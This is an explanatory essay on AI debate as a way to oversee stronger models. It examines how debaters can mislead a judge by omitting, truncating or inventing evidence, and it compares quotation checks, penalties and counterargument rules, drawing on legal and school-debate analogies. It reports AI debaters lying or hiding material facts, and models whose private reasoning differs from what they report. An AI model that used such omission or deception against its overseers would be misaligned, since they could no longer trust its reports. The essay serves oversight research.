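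The judge must also use the verification marks correctly. Khan and colleagues found that their language-model judges sometimes trusted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. This lets a dishonest debater answer a genuine passage with an invented one. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up or repeated themselves. The researchers think reliable quoting was probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo won more often than the other debaters.

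### What happens without quotations

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of quotations by running debates and consultancies with arguments only, quotations only, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played the experts and the judge. In both protocols, the judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only.

Arguments alone gave a poor result because an expert with no need to quote can invent a plot in which its answer is right, and a judge who hasn't read the story cannot tell that the plot is invented. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their positive results to settings where debaters can provide verified evidence.

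The good result for quotations alone is more surprising. Without arguments, the experts can do little except choose passages, as the agents in the image game chose cells. A dishonest expert could have misled the judge through its choice of passages, but it did worse than when it could also explain them. At least for this judge and these stories, commentary helped the dishonest side more than selection did. Khan and colleagues still kept the version that combines quotations with arguments, because people find it more natural to read and it is closer to how they would use such a system.

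A hospital board could hardly decide from quotations alone, since no passage in the file compares the benefit of shorter waits with the harm of missed sepsis. Somebody has to explain what the trial means for this hospital, which again creates an opportunity to mislead the board.

The selection of quotations also remained a problem in the combined version, where human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. The researchers read the debates that the judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly. In consultancy, the most common cause of error was that the judge failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues had found much the same two failures with human experts. Both experiments used verified quotations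 throughout, so the check didn't prevent either failure.

### What one genuine passage can do

A quotation check proves that a passage exists, but it cannot show whether the selection is fair, because that depends on the passages nobody quoted. The 2026 rerun of the image game showed this problem in its simplest form, since genuine fragments alone could mislead a model that did not account for selection.

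The check still helps against omission, because the opponent can answer with a passage that nobody can dismiss as invented. Without it, a debater confronted with the sepsis trial could claim that the opponent had made the trial up, and the board member would have only one debater's word against the other's. The last link of the exposure chain, the judge's acceptance of the item (*j*), has two steps:

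*j = r × m*

Here *r* is the probability that the judge believes the item is genuine, and *m* is the probability that a judge who believes this also accepts that the item matters. Suppose *m* is 0.8 for the sepsis trial, and without a check the board member would believe the opponent half the time, so *r* is 0.5. Then *j* is 0.4. With the earlier values for the other links, the probability of exposure is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18. A reliable check that the judge trusts raises *r* to 1 and doubles the probability of exposure to 0.36.

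The check can do no more than that through this link. The opponent may still lack the trial or fail to mention it, and the board member may still misjudge its importance. An opponent who expects to be believed has more reason to spend words on the trial, so the check may also raise *s* a little. But the experiments with stories suggest that choosing the right passage at the right time remains difficult even when the judge is certain to accept it as genuine.

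Verified quotations are especially effective against claims about what a source does not contain. A judge can prompt such a claim with a question. For example, if the board member asks whether anything in the file suggests that the tool is unsafe, the debater who left out the trial can disclose it, avoid the question or say that there is no such evidence. The last answer is a claim about the whole file, so no excerpt can prove it, but the opponent can refute it by quoting the sentence about the 9 patients.

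Participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment noted in feedback sessions that a dishonest consultant who is asked for contrary evidence can simply reply that the story contains none, and nobody can refute this. In a debate, the same reply turns an omission into a false statement that the opponent can disprove, and the experiment's judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

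The participants also developed ways for a judge to look for omissions when the consultant had no opponent. The judge could ask for evidence against the opposing answer instead of evidence for it, which made it harder for the consultant to claim that the story had no relevant evidence. The judge could also request the text around a quotation or a sample from a part of the story that the consultant had avoided. Or the judge could describe how the opposing answer might be true and make the consultant disprove it. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the right evidence, but the researchers expect this to be harder with larger bodies of evidence and more capable experts.

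There is less evidence that questions help when the debater has an opponent. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. Language-model judges were less accurate when another model questioned the debaters. The judge's request for the missing text in *The Cool War* was useful, but these results suggest that such successes may be uncommon or that other questions distract the debaters. Neither experiment tested the narrower rule of asking every debater whether the source contains evidence against its answer.

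This approach also depends on the debater making a definite claim. "The file reports no trial in which the tool missed patients with sepsis" is easy to refute. "Nothing in the file should worry the board" is much harder, because the debater can accept that the trial is genuine but argue that a newer version of the tool will fix the problem. Some omissions can't be revealed by a single passage. If the tool's accuracy fell slightly every month, the evidence might be a long table of figures, none of them alarming alone. Michael and colleagues raise a similar concern about knowledge that rests on complex patterns or many examples, which a debater may be unable to show in a few short passages.

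### Training debaters to win

The debaters in these experiments were people or models that researchers had prompted to argue. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead trained a model to debate. They first trained an openly available 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on debate transcripts that the two earlier teams had collected. They then had the model debate copies of itself and produce alternative speeches for the same side, and trained it to favour the speeches that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

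The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during debate training. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement. The debaters' reward depended on the judge's confidence in their answers, not on whether they had told the truth or disclosed anything. An omission could therefore reduce a debater's reward only by lowering that confidence, for instance after the opponent quoted the missing passage.

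The researchers also had to train the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Before training, it sided with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A judge that tends to accept whatever case it is given makes omission easy. Training helped it estimate more accurately how often a consultant is wrong, much as the image researchers had trained their judge to expect selected evidence.

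Arnesen and colleagues also separated the effect of the opponent's choice of evidence from the effect of its replies. In ordinary consultancy, the judge reads one consultant's case. In "double consultancy", it reads two cases for opposite answers side by side, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so much of the benefit of an opponent seems to come from a second selection of evidence. A consultant arguing for waiting would probably quote the sepsis trial because it is good evidence, even without knowing that the other side had left it out.

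This makes the trial easier to reveal than the exposure chain might suggest. Replies are still useful because a consultant who has not seen the other case cannot correct a truncated quotation or refute a false denial. Accuracy also rose with persuasiveness in debate but not in double consultancy. But the consultants had trained to win alone, so it's unclear whether consultants trained in pairs would have done better.

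Verification settles little when both sides have a genuine quotation, as a debate between two fully trained copies of the model shows. The question was why a family in a story was travelling together. One debater said they were missionaries who wanted to colonise new planets and quoted a character's plan to build a community and have many children. The other said they hoped to make money and quoted the grandfather talking about the hundred million dollars he had made. In their second speeches, each accused the other of misreading its quotation. The first then claimed that the story mentions no financial motive for the journey, and the second claimed that it mentions no religious or humanitarian motive.

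A single passage can refute denials like these. But both debaters wrote their second speeches at the same time, and the debate then ended, so neither could answer the other's denial. The judge had to weigh two sweeping claims about a story it had not read, with no further quotations to test them. Verified quotations can work against such claims only if the opponent has a turn after the debater makes them.

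### From one story to the open web

The story experiments had an unusually convenient source because the debaters had the complete text, and if the story said Pashkov pocketed an invoice, he did. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used web pages instead, and an accurate quotation from a web page can still be false.

The researchers chose 121 factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks. In debate, one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. They argued over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was right about half the time. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with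 sceptical ones, and they completed 448 sessions of each protocol.

Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points among sceptics, which was not statistically significant. The consultancy results also show how persuasive a one-sided selection of cited evidence can be. When people began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

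Part of debate's advantage may have come from how the researchers chose the judges. All 68 judges took part in consultancy first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more experienced and perhaps more careful. They were only slightly more accurate before reading any arguments, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at using what they read.

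Opponents do seem to have introduced evidence the other side had left out. The researchers used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the experts' persuasion techniques. Both models detected the use of conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies, depending on the judge's views and whether the consultant was right. This category is broader than exposing an omission, since a debater can present conflicting evidence without showing that the opponent left out anything material.

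The citation rules were looser than the earlier quotation checks. For each claim, the researchers collected the top 15 results from a Google search and had GPT-4o expand the short search excerpts to give the experts enough to cite. They deliberately included both factual pages and misinformation that supported the false version of the claim. They told consultants who knew the judge's background to write mostly in their own words, highlight key points of five to ten words and add the web address after each. Under the corresponding instructions for language-model judges, evidence counted as verified if it had both the highlighting and an address.

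Those instructions did not require the highlighted words to appear on the page, so a consultant could satisfy the rule with a paraphrase and the judge would see it as verified. Even words that matched exactly might have matched GPT-4o's expanded text instead of the original page, although the researchers say they took care to keep the expansions accurate. The instructions also encouraged selection, because consultants were told to use their sources strategically to support their own side and that winning mattered more than absolute honesty.

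A citation can go wrong in more ways than a quotation from a known story. The page may not exist, may not contain the words or may not support the claim, and even a page that passes these tests may be mistaken. Software can check the first two points, but the others need judgement. In the hospital debate, debaters could take verified quotations about the tool's safety from both the supplier's brochure and the report of the sepsis trial. The board member would still have to decide which source to believe. Verification would prevent a debater from dismissing the trial as invented, but the debater could still argue that it was badly run.

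Quotations also settle claims about missing evidence less decisively on the web than in a story. One passage is enough to refute the claim that a story never mentions a motive. One web page can refute the claim that nobody has ever reported a problem, but that page may be misinformation. When an honest debater correctly says that no reliable study has found a particular effect, the opponent can respond with a genuine quotation from an unreliable study. The quotation proves only that someone made the contrary claim, but the honest debater must use part of its next speech to explain why the source is untrustworthy.

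The researchers repeated the test with 184 claims about climate change, with only language models as judges. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced accuracy, while debate produced steadier results. But GPT-4o's verdicts in the debates depended on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first. Overall accuracy on this set is hard to interpret because about 80% of the claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would score about 80%.

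Neither the COVID-19 nor the climate experiment included debates without citations, so the study cannot show how much the citations contributed. Khan and colleagues' comparison is more direct evidence that quoting helps, but each debate covered a single story, quotations had to strictly match the text, and GPT-4-Turbo was the only judge. A comparable test on the web would need to vary the strength of the check, from requiring only a web address to requiring an exact match with the original page, and count how often debaters used the check to reveal what their opponents had left out.

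## Penalties for omissions that the opponent exposes

Verified quotations help an opponent prove that a missing item exists, but they don't penalize the debater for leaving it out. In the hospital debate, a debater arguing for adopting now that mentions the sepsis trial ends with 45% of the board member's support. One that hides it ends with 70% if the opponent fails to expose the omission and 45% if the opponent succeeds. Hiding the trial never hurts the debater and sometimes helps, so a debater that cares only about winning should always try it. A penalty changes this by leaving an exposed debater worse off than if it had disclosed the item itself.

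### How large the penalty must be

Let *g* be what an unexposed omission adds to the debater's chance of winning, and let *F* be what exposure takes away. Both are measured from the chance the debater would have had if it had disclosed the item. If the probability of exposure is *p*, the expected gain from omitting is:

*(1 − p)g − pF*

Omission stops paying when this is negative, which means:

*F > g(1 − p)/p*

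The required penalty rises quickly as exposure becomes less likely. The table shows the case of a debater that would have an even chance of winning after full disclosure and can raise that chance by ten percentage points by omitting something.

| Probability of exposure (*p*) | Penalty must exceed | Chance of winning after exposure must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 10% |
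| 0.1 | 0.90 | Impossible |

Even an automatic loss can take away only the debater's chance of winning, so it deters an omission only if the opponent is likely enough to expose it. If the debater's chance of winning is *w* after disclosure and *w + g* after an unexposed omission, the probability of exposure, *p*, must be above *g/(w + g)*. With *g* at 0.10, that threshold is about 17% for a debater with an even chance, so an automatic loss won't deter an omission that the opponent exposes one time in ten. The threshold is 11% for a debater with an 80% chance and 33% for one with a 20% chance. The threat of losing is therefore least effective against the debater with the weakest case, which probably has the most to hide.

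The hospital debate is close to this limit. If the board member's support is treated as the chance of winning, *w* is 0.45 and *g* is 0.25, so the probability of exposure must be above 0.357. The exposure chain gave 0.36 with verified quotations, so the verdict could deter the omission only if it cut the board member's support to about half a percent. Without verified quotations the probability was 0.18, and no verdict would be harsh enough.

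A different reward can get around the limit. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for its answer. Under this rule, a rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.26 points, while a fall from 50% to 10% subtracts 2.32. Suppose an omission produces that rise if it goes unnoticed, but has a one-in-ten chance of exposure. It would no longer improve the debater's expected score if exposure cut the judge's confidence from 50% to just under 10%. The researchers used the score to rank human debaters, not to deter omission. The rule would also heavily penalize an honest debater whom the judge wrongly disbelieved.

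Another option is to leave the verdict unchanged and subtract a penalty from the debater's training reward. Designers can make the penalty as large as they like, but a larger penalty also makes mistakes more harmful.

The formula also assumes that debaters respond to the real probability of exposure. A model in training can do this without knowing the probability, because its average reward reflects it. A model that has only been prompted to debate has to guess. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked ten models to privately estimate their chances of winning in 60 policy debates. The estimates should have averaged 50%, since the two sides' chances add up to 100%, but they averaged 72.9% after the opening speech and 83.3% after the last one. The researchers didn't ask about exposure, but debaters this confident may also underrate the risk of being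 caught.

### What judges in AI debates have punished

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that judges should punish misleading behaviour that the other player reveals, even if the game then fails to answer the original question. They accepted losing some correct verdicts in return for better incentives. Their wording covers misleading omissions as well as lies.

Michael and colleagues describe the 2018 rule more narrowly, as an automatic vote against any debater caught in a lie. In 2023 they decided not to use it, because honest debaters can misread a story and a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied. They instead asked their judges only how likely each answer was to be correct.

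A norm against lying formed anyway, and judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, because some dishonest debaters persuaded the judge that the honest debater was the liar, and some honest debaters made real mistakes. At least one debater who had the right answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong (about two debates), the opponent had exposed a false statement by the honest side. The researchers still expect the norm to become more useful as debaters improve and make fewer innocent errors. Their judges learned the correct answer after every debate, so they could find out how often a debater caught lying was defending the wrong answer, but the hospital's board member would not have that practice.

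Under Prasad and Nguyen's judging guidance, debaters must instead answer every major opposing argument, and "dropped arguments are considered conceded". Replies that first appear in the final speech count for less. Competitive debating has a similar convention, which Irving and colleagues deliberately rejected. They wanted a debater to be able to win by pointing out one flaw in the opponent's case, since this keeps debates short.

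These rules treat the debater for adopting now quite differently. Suppose that in each case below the opponent produces the sepsis trial.

| Judging rule | The debater had said that no hospital has had trouble with the tool | The debater had not mentioned the trial | The debater does not reply once the opponent cites the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish misleading behaviour once revealed (2018) | Punished | Punished if the judge finds the silence misleading | Not covered |
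| Norm against obvious lies (2023) | Punished | Not covered | Not covered |
| Treat dropped arguments as conceded (2025) | Not covered | Not covered | Punished |

Only the 2018 wording covers the omission itself. The rule on dropped arguments helps the opponent expose an omission, because the debater can't ignore the trial once the opponent has cited it. But a short reply, such as a claim that the supplier has since improved the tool, may satisfy the rule. The rule also applies to the opponent, who may have to answer minor points with words needed to discuss the trial.

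Prasad and Nguyen's results don't show whether the rule improves verdicts. Their six AI judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time even though the researchers had tried to balance the topics. They had no reliable way to tell who deserved to win and based none of their main findings on the verdicts.

### The adverse inference in American courts

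American courts have long dealt with spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party should have kept. One remedy is an adverse inference, in which the judge or jury presumes that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost or destroyed it. This remedy can work even if nobody learns what the evidence contained.

Suppose that a patient with sepsis sues the hospital because the triage tool ranked her as non-urgent, and that the hospital has deleted the tool's logs from that night. The logs were electronic, so Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies. The court first has to settle three points:

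1. The hospital should have preserved the logs because it was in a lawsuit or expected one.
2. It lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them.
3. Nobody can restore or replace them, for example from a copy held by the supplier.

If all three conditions hold and the loss has harmed the patient's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. It may go further only if it finds that the hospital intended to keep her from using the logs. The court may then presume that the logs were unfavourable to the hospital, or instruct the jury that it may or must presume so.

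The rule's two levels correspond to exposure and penalty. A measure that only cures the harm puts the patient roughly where she would have been with the logs. If it works perfectly, *F* is zero, and a hospital with damaging logs loses nothing by deleting them and hoping that nobody notices. The presumption can deter deletion because it can leave the hospital worse off than the real logs would have.

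The intent requirement for electronic evidence dates from December 2015. Before then, according to the law journal article *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several federal appeals courts had held that negligence could justify an adverse inference, while others disagreed. The committee that drafted the new rule rejected that position. In a note quoted by the legal software company Logikcull, it called the available measures "very severe" and reserved them for parties that acted with intent. The change doesn't cover physical evidence, so some courts could still have allowed the inference if the hospital had carelessly shredded paper triage sheets instead of deleting logs.

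Requiring proof of intent protects careless parties from a punishment meant for dishonest ones, but intent is hard to prove. *Unintentional Consequences?*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a case in Maryland federal court where the evidence of intent fell short. This difficulty weakens deterrence in the same way as a lower chance of exposure. If the opponent exposes the missing trial 36% of the time but can prove intent in only a quarter of those cases, the penalty applies 9% of the time. Deterring an omission that gains 0.10 would then take a penalty of just over 1, which is more than any verdict can impose.

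Developers can often read the reasoning a model writes before it speaks, but that reasoning isn't always reliable evidence of whether the model intended to mislead. When Prasad and Nguyen's debaters estimated their chances numerically in their private notes, they then reported a different figure 9% to 20% of the time, depending on the experiment. A penalty for material omission would also fall on careless debaters, because material omission doesn't depend on intention.

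The adverse inference also covers a narrower set of omissions than those in AI debate, because it applies only to evidence that the other side can no longer use. If the hospital hands over the logs and its lawyer never mentions them in court, Rule 37(e) offers no remedy, since the patient's lawyer can present them. The rule protects the opponent's access to the evidence, which is *a* in the exposure chain, but still relies on the opponent to present it.

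### Evidence rules in school debating

The National Speech & Debate Association, which runs competitions for American schools, has rules on how debaters may use published evidence. The main offences are distortion, non-existent evidence, clipping and straw arguments. Distortion means substantially altering the author's conclusions by adding or deleting words. The other three are easiest to explain using the hospital debate.

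Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Event Rules Manual* (2022), one form of the non-existent evidence offence is having the original source but declining to give it to an opponent who asks for it. A debater who quoted the sepsis report but refused the opponent's request for the rest of it would commit this offence. Clipping is claiming to have read out a whole marked passage after skipping part of it. A straw argument presents a claim as an author's own view when the author stated it only to refute or describe it. If the report included the supplier's claim that the tool is safe for sepsis patients only to refute it, quoting that claim as the report's conclusion would be a straw argument.

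The rule on distortion covers a gap in the quotation check. The check accepts a quotation from the sepsis report that stops just before the exception for patients with sepsis, which an adjudicator could reasonably call distortion. But the check rejects every paraphrase, whereas the National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate Evidence Rules* (2015) disallowed a paraphrase only when no original source was available to verify it.

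None of these offences covers a debater who quotes the 18-minute cut in waiting times accurately and never mentions the trial. The rules punish a debater for what it leaves out of a source it uses, but not for ignoring other sources. This narrower kind of omission is much easier to detect, because the opponent knows which source to open and the adjudicator can compare the quotation with the original. An AI protocol could also automatically show the judge the sentences around each quotation. If that exposed misleadingly shortened quotations 90% of the time, a penalty of only 0.011 would be enough to deter a debater who stood to gain 0.10 from one.

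The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) also sets requirements for accusations. A protest must identify the round and the team, and describe the specific infraction with supporting detail. The coach must file it promptly, a separate panel decides it, and the coach who filed it cannot appeal. When someone makes a formal charge during a round, the league has traditionally had the judge stop the round to examine the evidence, and the accuser loses if there was no violation.

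The separate panel may be the most useful of these features for AI debate. The hospital's board member hasn't read the file and can't easily tell whether an omission is serious. A second judge, with time to read the relevant part of the file, could rule on the charge while the board member decides only what the hospital should do.

### Honest debaters leave things out too

Each debater must leave out at least six of the ten findings in the hospital file, so a rule that penalized every exposed omission would penalize both. The rule could instead penalize only material omissions. Under the ten-point threshold used earlier, the judge could then penalize the debater who favors adopting now if that debater left out the trial, while the debater who favors waiting could leave out the nurses' survey without penalty.

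With an AI judge, researchers could test directly how material an omitted item is. They could give one copy of the judge the transcript and another copy the transcript plus the omitted item, stated neutrally and without the accusation. The difference between the two copies' probabilities would show how much the item matters to that judge. This keeps an indignant speech from making a minor omission seem important. The test doesn't help if the judge overreacts to the item itself, and testing items one at a time will miss those that matter only together.

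Honest debaters will still sometimes omit material findings, for example because they don't notice them or run out of words. Suppose that debaters with the wrong answer are four times as likely to be exposed for an omission as debaters with the right one. If a judge initially gives a debater a 50% chance of being right and aims only to reach the correct answer, exposure should lower that chance to 20%, a penalty of 0.30. But if omissions are exposed 20% of the time, deterring a gain of 0.10 takes a penalty of more than 0.40. The judge would have to punish the debater more than the evidence justifies and would sometimes reject the right answer as a result.

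Irving and colleagues accepted this drawback, at least in principle. It is serious in training, because a debater that loses with the right answer learns to give a different answer. This is a strong argument for keeping the penalty separate from the verdict. The judge can then report its best estimate of the answer, and the debater still receives a penalty for the omission.

### When accusations pay

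Debate is usually zero-sum, so a large penalty for omission also gives the opponent a large reward for convincing the judge that an omission was serious. The opponent can always find an omission to cite, because even an honest speech leaves out most of the file.

A cost for failed accusations would discourage weak ones. Let *C* be that cost, *q* the probability that the judge accepts a trivial charge, and *j*, as before, the probability that it accepts a serious one. A trivial charge wins *F* with probability *q* and costs *C* otherwise, so it doesn't pay if:

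*C > qF/(1 − q)*

Serious charges must remain worthwhile, which requires:

*C < jF/(1 − j)*

A penalty for failed accusations works only if the judge can tell serious charges from trivial ones. If the penalty for an omission is 0.40 and the judge accepts 80% of serious charges and 20% of trivial ones, any penalty between 0.10 and 1.60 for a failed accusation will discourage trivial charges without discouraging serious ones. If the judge accepts only 40% of serious charges, the range shrinks to between 0.10 and about 0.27. If it accepts both kinds equally often, any penalty that deters trivial charges deters serious ones too.

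It may also make the opponent more cautious. An opponent that isn't sure how the judge will react to the trial might not mention it, which lowers *s*, the chance that the opponent uses the evidence it has. If *s* fell from 50% to 25% in the hospital debate, the probability of exposure would fall from 0.36 to 0.18, and the penalty needed for a gain of 0.10 would rise from 0.18 to 0.46. A protocol can partly avoid this by letting the opponent cite the trial as an ordinary argument and attaching risk only to a formal request for a penalty.

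### Whether the judge checks the charge

Penalties therefore depend heavily on whether judges check what an opponent tells them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a similar setup. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the problem and the full solution, so it could check the critic's objections.

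Critics helped only in the three pairings of models whose judges checked the solutions. In the correct verdicts reviewed from full debates, these judges had worked through the problem themselves in 91% to 100% of cases. The judges in the other two pairings did so in 31% and 53% of cases, down from 82% and 67% in consultancy. They tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions. Since both problems appeared together, the experiment can't show which one kept the critics from helping.

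Even judges that check can follow a mistaken critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a June 2026 update to the same research, reports judges' recall, roughly the share of cases they judged correctly. Across three pairings of judge and critic, recall was between 0.78 and 0.90 when the critic was right and between 0.47 and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Recall fell most in a pairing whose judge had shown its own working in nearly all the correct verdicts reviewed. The researchers suspect that judges mostly accepted the critic's view without verifying it, despite prompts to do so. Critics probably made more of their mistakes on hard questions, which would account for part of the drop. The judge and critic also came from the same family of models and may have shared blind spots.

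These critics had little reason to raise false objections, because they were free to agree with the proposer and weren't trained to win. Their mistakes, especially on the logic puzzles, were mostly failures to object to wrong solutions, and they seldom invented flaws. A critic rewarded for every accepted objection might behave very differently.

Elasky and colleagues have also outlined a reward that would penalise both models when they agree on a wrong answer. This would give the critic a reason to speak up, the step in the exposure chain where human debaters often failed. Applying the penalty requires knowing the right answer, so it could train critics on programming problems but could not be used directly on the hospital's decision.

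### Omissions that neither side wants to expose

A penalty works only if the opponent gains from exposing the omission, and some omissions suit both debaters. According to the file, the department is six triage nurses short. Hiring them might be better than adopting the tool now or waiting a year, but neither debater is arguing for that, so neither benefits from raising it, however large the penalty. An omission may also leave the verdict unchanged but affect what the board member believes about the supplier, the nurses or the next decision. Holland and colleagues show more generally that a debater can win honestly and still be free to choose which true claims the judge hears.

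## Requiring each debater to state the strongest case against itself

With penalties, the opponent has to find what is missing. A counterargument section requires each debater to argue against its own answer, so the debater who favors adopting the triage tool also has to write a short case for waiting.

Requiring a debater to state the strongest case against itself gives the opponent a statement to attack, which silence about the sepsis trial does not. If the debater writes that the best reason to wait is the retrained version due in ten months, an opponent that has the trial can show that this claim about the file is wrong.

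A damaging fact may also carry more weight when the side it damages brings it up. *Playing with Fire* (Stanchi, 2008) reviews what persuasion research implies for lawyers with bad facts, and describes a view among some trial lawyers called sponsorship theory. On this view, jurors expect lawyers to present their best case, so they assume any bad fact a lawyer volunteers is important. If the board member reasons the same way, she will take the trial more seriously when the debater for adopting now brings it up. That would raise *j*, the chance that the judge accepts that an item matters.

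No published experiment seems to have tested a counterargument section in AI debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a related protocol, in which two models that start with different answers look for the exact point on which they disagree. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But the models shared the goal of finding the right answer, so they lost nothing by admitting a weakness. The researchers also assume that the models generally follow instructions, and they expect a dishonest model to undermine both protocols similarly. A counterargument section has to work even though the debater loses reward when the judge finds the section convincing.

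### Versions of the rule

A debater that writes the case against itself before seeing the opponent's opening has to work out that case unaided. If it writes the section afterwards, it can repeat the opponent's main point, which gives the judge no new information. A section written after the opening is therefore useful only if the rule asks for the strongest point that the opponent has not yet made.

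Both debaters should write their statements at the same time, whenever in the debate those statements are due. In 2025, Carro and colleagues compared debates on subjective questions in which both models wrote at once with debates in which one model first saw the other's latest argument. When the models took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings.

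The rule can also allow or forbid a reply. Suppose the debater for adopting now discloses the trial and has a good answer, such as a plan for nurses to check every patient with signs of infection. If the rule forbids a reply, the debater has to leave the board member with an objection it could have answered. If the rule allows one, the debater can use the section mainly to argue its reply.

Somebody also has to decide whether the section gave the strongest case. The board member can tell whether a section is well written but not what is missing from it. The opponent would gain by failing every section, even a perfect one. The second judge suggested earlier for ruling on penalties is a better choice because that judge can read the file, but is also more expensive.

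### The lawyer's duty to cite the other side's law

American lawyers already have a narrow duty of this kind. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that states can adopt, including Rule 3.3 on candour towards courts. Part (a)(2) of that rule, which appears in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Candor toward the tribunal*, forbids a lawyer to knowingly withhold legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client and that the opposing lawyer has not mentioned.

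In the earlier example of the patient with sepsis who sues the hospital, the hospital's lawyer might know that the state's highest court has held hospitals liable for errors by triage software, while the patient's lawyer has missed the ruling. The hospital's lawyer must then cite it, though she may argue that it was wrong or doesn't fit this case. She doesn't have to cite a similar ruling from another state, or one she never found. This part of the rule also doesn't require her to mention the sepsis trial, because the duty covers only law and the trial is a fact.

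The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* (2019) traces the duty to a 1908 canon that called for "candor and fairness". In 1935 the association's ethics committee read the canon as requiring lawyers to disclose adverse decisions. In 1949 it proposed a broad test, under which lawyers would have to disclose an overlooked decision if the court should clearly consider it. The usual justification is that courts need an accurate picture of the law to follow precedent. A mistake about the law can mislead later courts too, which may be why the duty applies even when the other side has a lawyer.

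A drafting commission tried to widen the rule in 1980, but the narrower wording survived. The commission's draft would have required lawyers to disclose any authority that would probably have a substantial effect on a material issue, a standard that resembles the definition of material omission in AI debate. According to Stanchi, opponents objected that this would turn the client's champion into a disinterested servant of the public, and predicted that lawyers would routinely defy it. The prediction had some support, since 93% of lawyers in a 1972 survey of the District of Columbia Bar said they would not disclose adverse authority that the other side had not cited.

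Even that wording is hard to enforce, because someone has to prove that the lawyer knew of the ruling. In some of the published cases that the ABA Journal discusses, the lawyer could hardly deny knowing. In a 2001 Alaska case, for example, a defence lawyer failed to cite a leading decision in which he had been the lawyer of record. An AI protocol has an advantage because it can log which documents it gave each debater, but the log cannot show whether the debater recognised a document as damaging.

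### How far an opponent replaces the duty

Rule 3.3(d) requires much more when only one side is present, as when a lawyer asks for an emergency order before the other party can respond. The lawyer must then tell the judge all the material facts she knows that the judge needs to make an informed decision, including the adverse ones. If the tool's supplier sought an urgent order to stop the hospital from publishing the sepsis trial, and only the supplier's lawyer appeared, she would have to tell the judge about the 9 patients.

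*Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that when only one side's lawyer appears at a hearing, the judge depends wholly on that lawyer for the facts. The duty of candor is also stricter about mistakes in these hearings, because a lawyer can breach it through carelessness, and some authority supports finding a breach when she failed to investigate. In consultancy, the judge depends on a single consultant in the same way, so by this reasoning the consultant should have to disclose everything material, whether or not anyone can prove that it meant to mislead.

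When an opponent is present, an advocate ordinarily has to present only one side because the opposing party is expected to present the other, according to commentary published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch. The same reasoning is an argument against requiring AI debaters to state the case against themselves at all. If the opponent will bring up the trial anyway, a counterargument section repeats it and uses words that both sides need.

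The value of the section therefore depends on how often the opponent fails. In the exposure chain, the opponent has the trial and raises it with probability *a × s*, which was 0.45 in the hospital example. Let *c* be the probability that the debater names the trial in its own section. If the two events are independent, the trial reaches the judge with probability:

*as + c(1 − as)*

If *c* is 0.5, the section increases this probability from 0.45 to about 0.73. It adds only five percentage points against a strong opponent that raises the trial 90% of the time, but 45 points against a weak one that raises it 10% of the time.

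A lawyer's fuller duty of disclosure depends on whether a hearing counts as one-sided, not on how strong the opponent is. *When Is Disclosure of 'Bad Facts' Required?* describes guidance under which a hearing counts as two-sided even if one party has no lawyer, or had sufficient notice and chose not to appear. The fuller duty can therefore lapse when nobody is there to present the other side. For adverse law, a Texas law professor quoted by the ABA Journal suggests that the rule already allows for an opponent who fails to disclose it, since a lawyer has to disclose only what the opponent has not. There is no similar safeguard for adverse facts.

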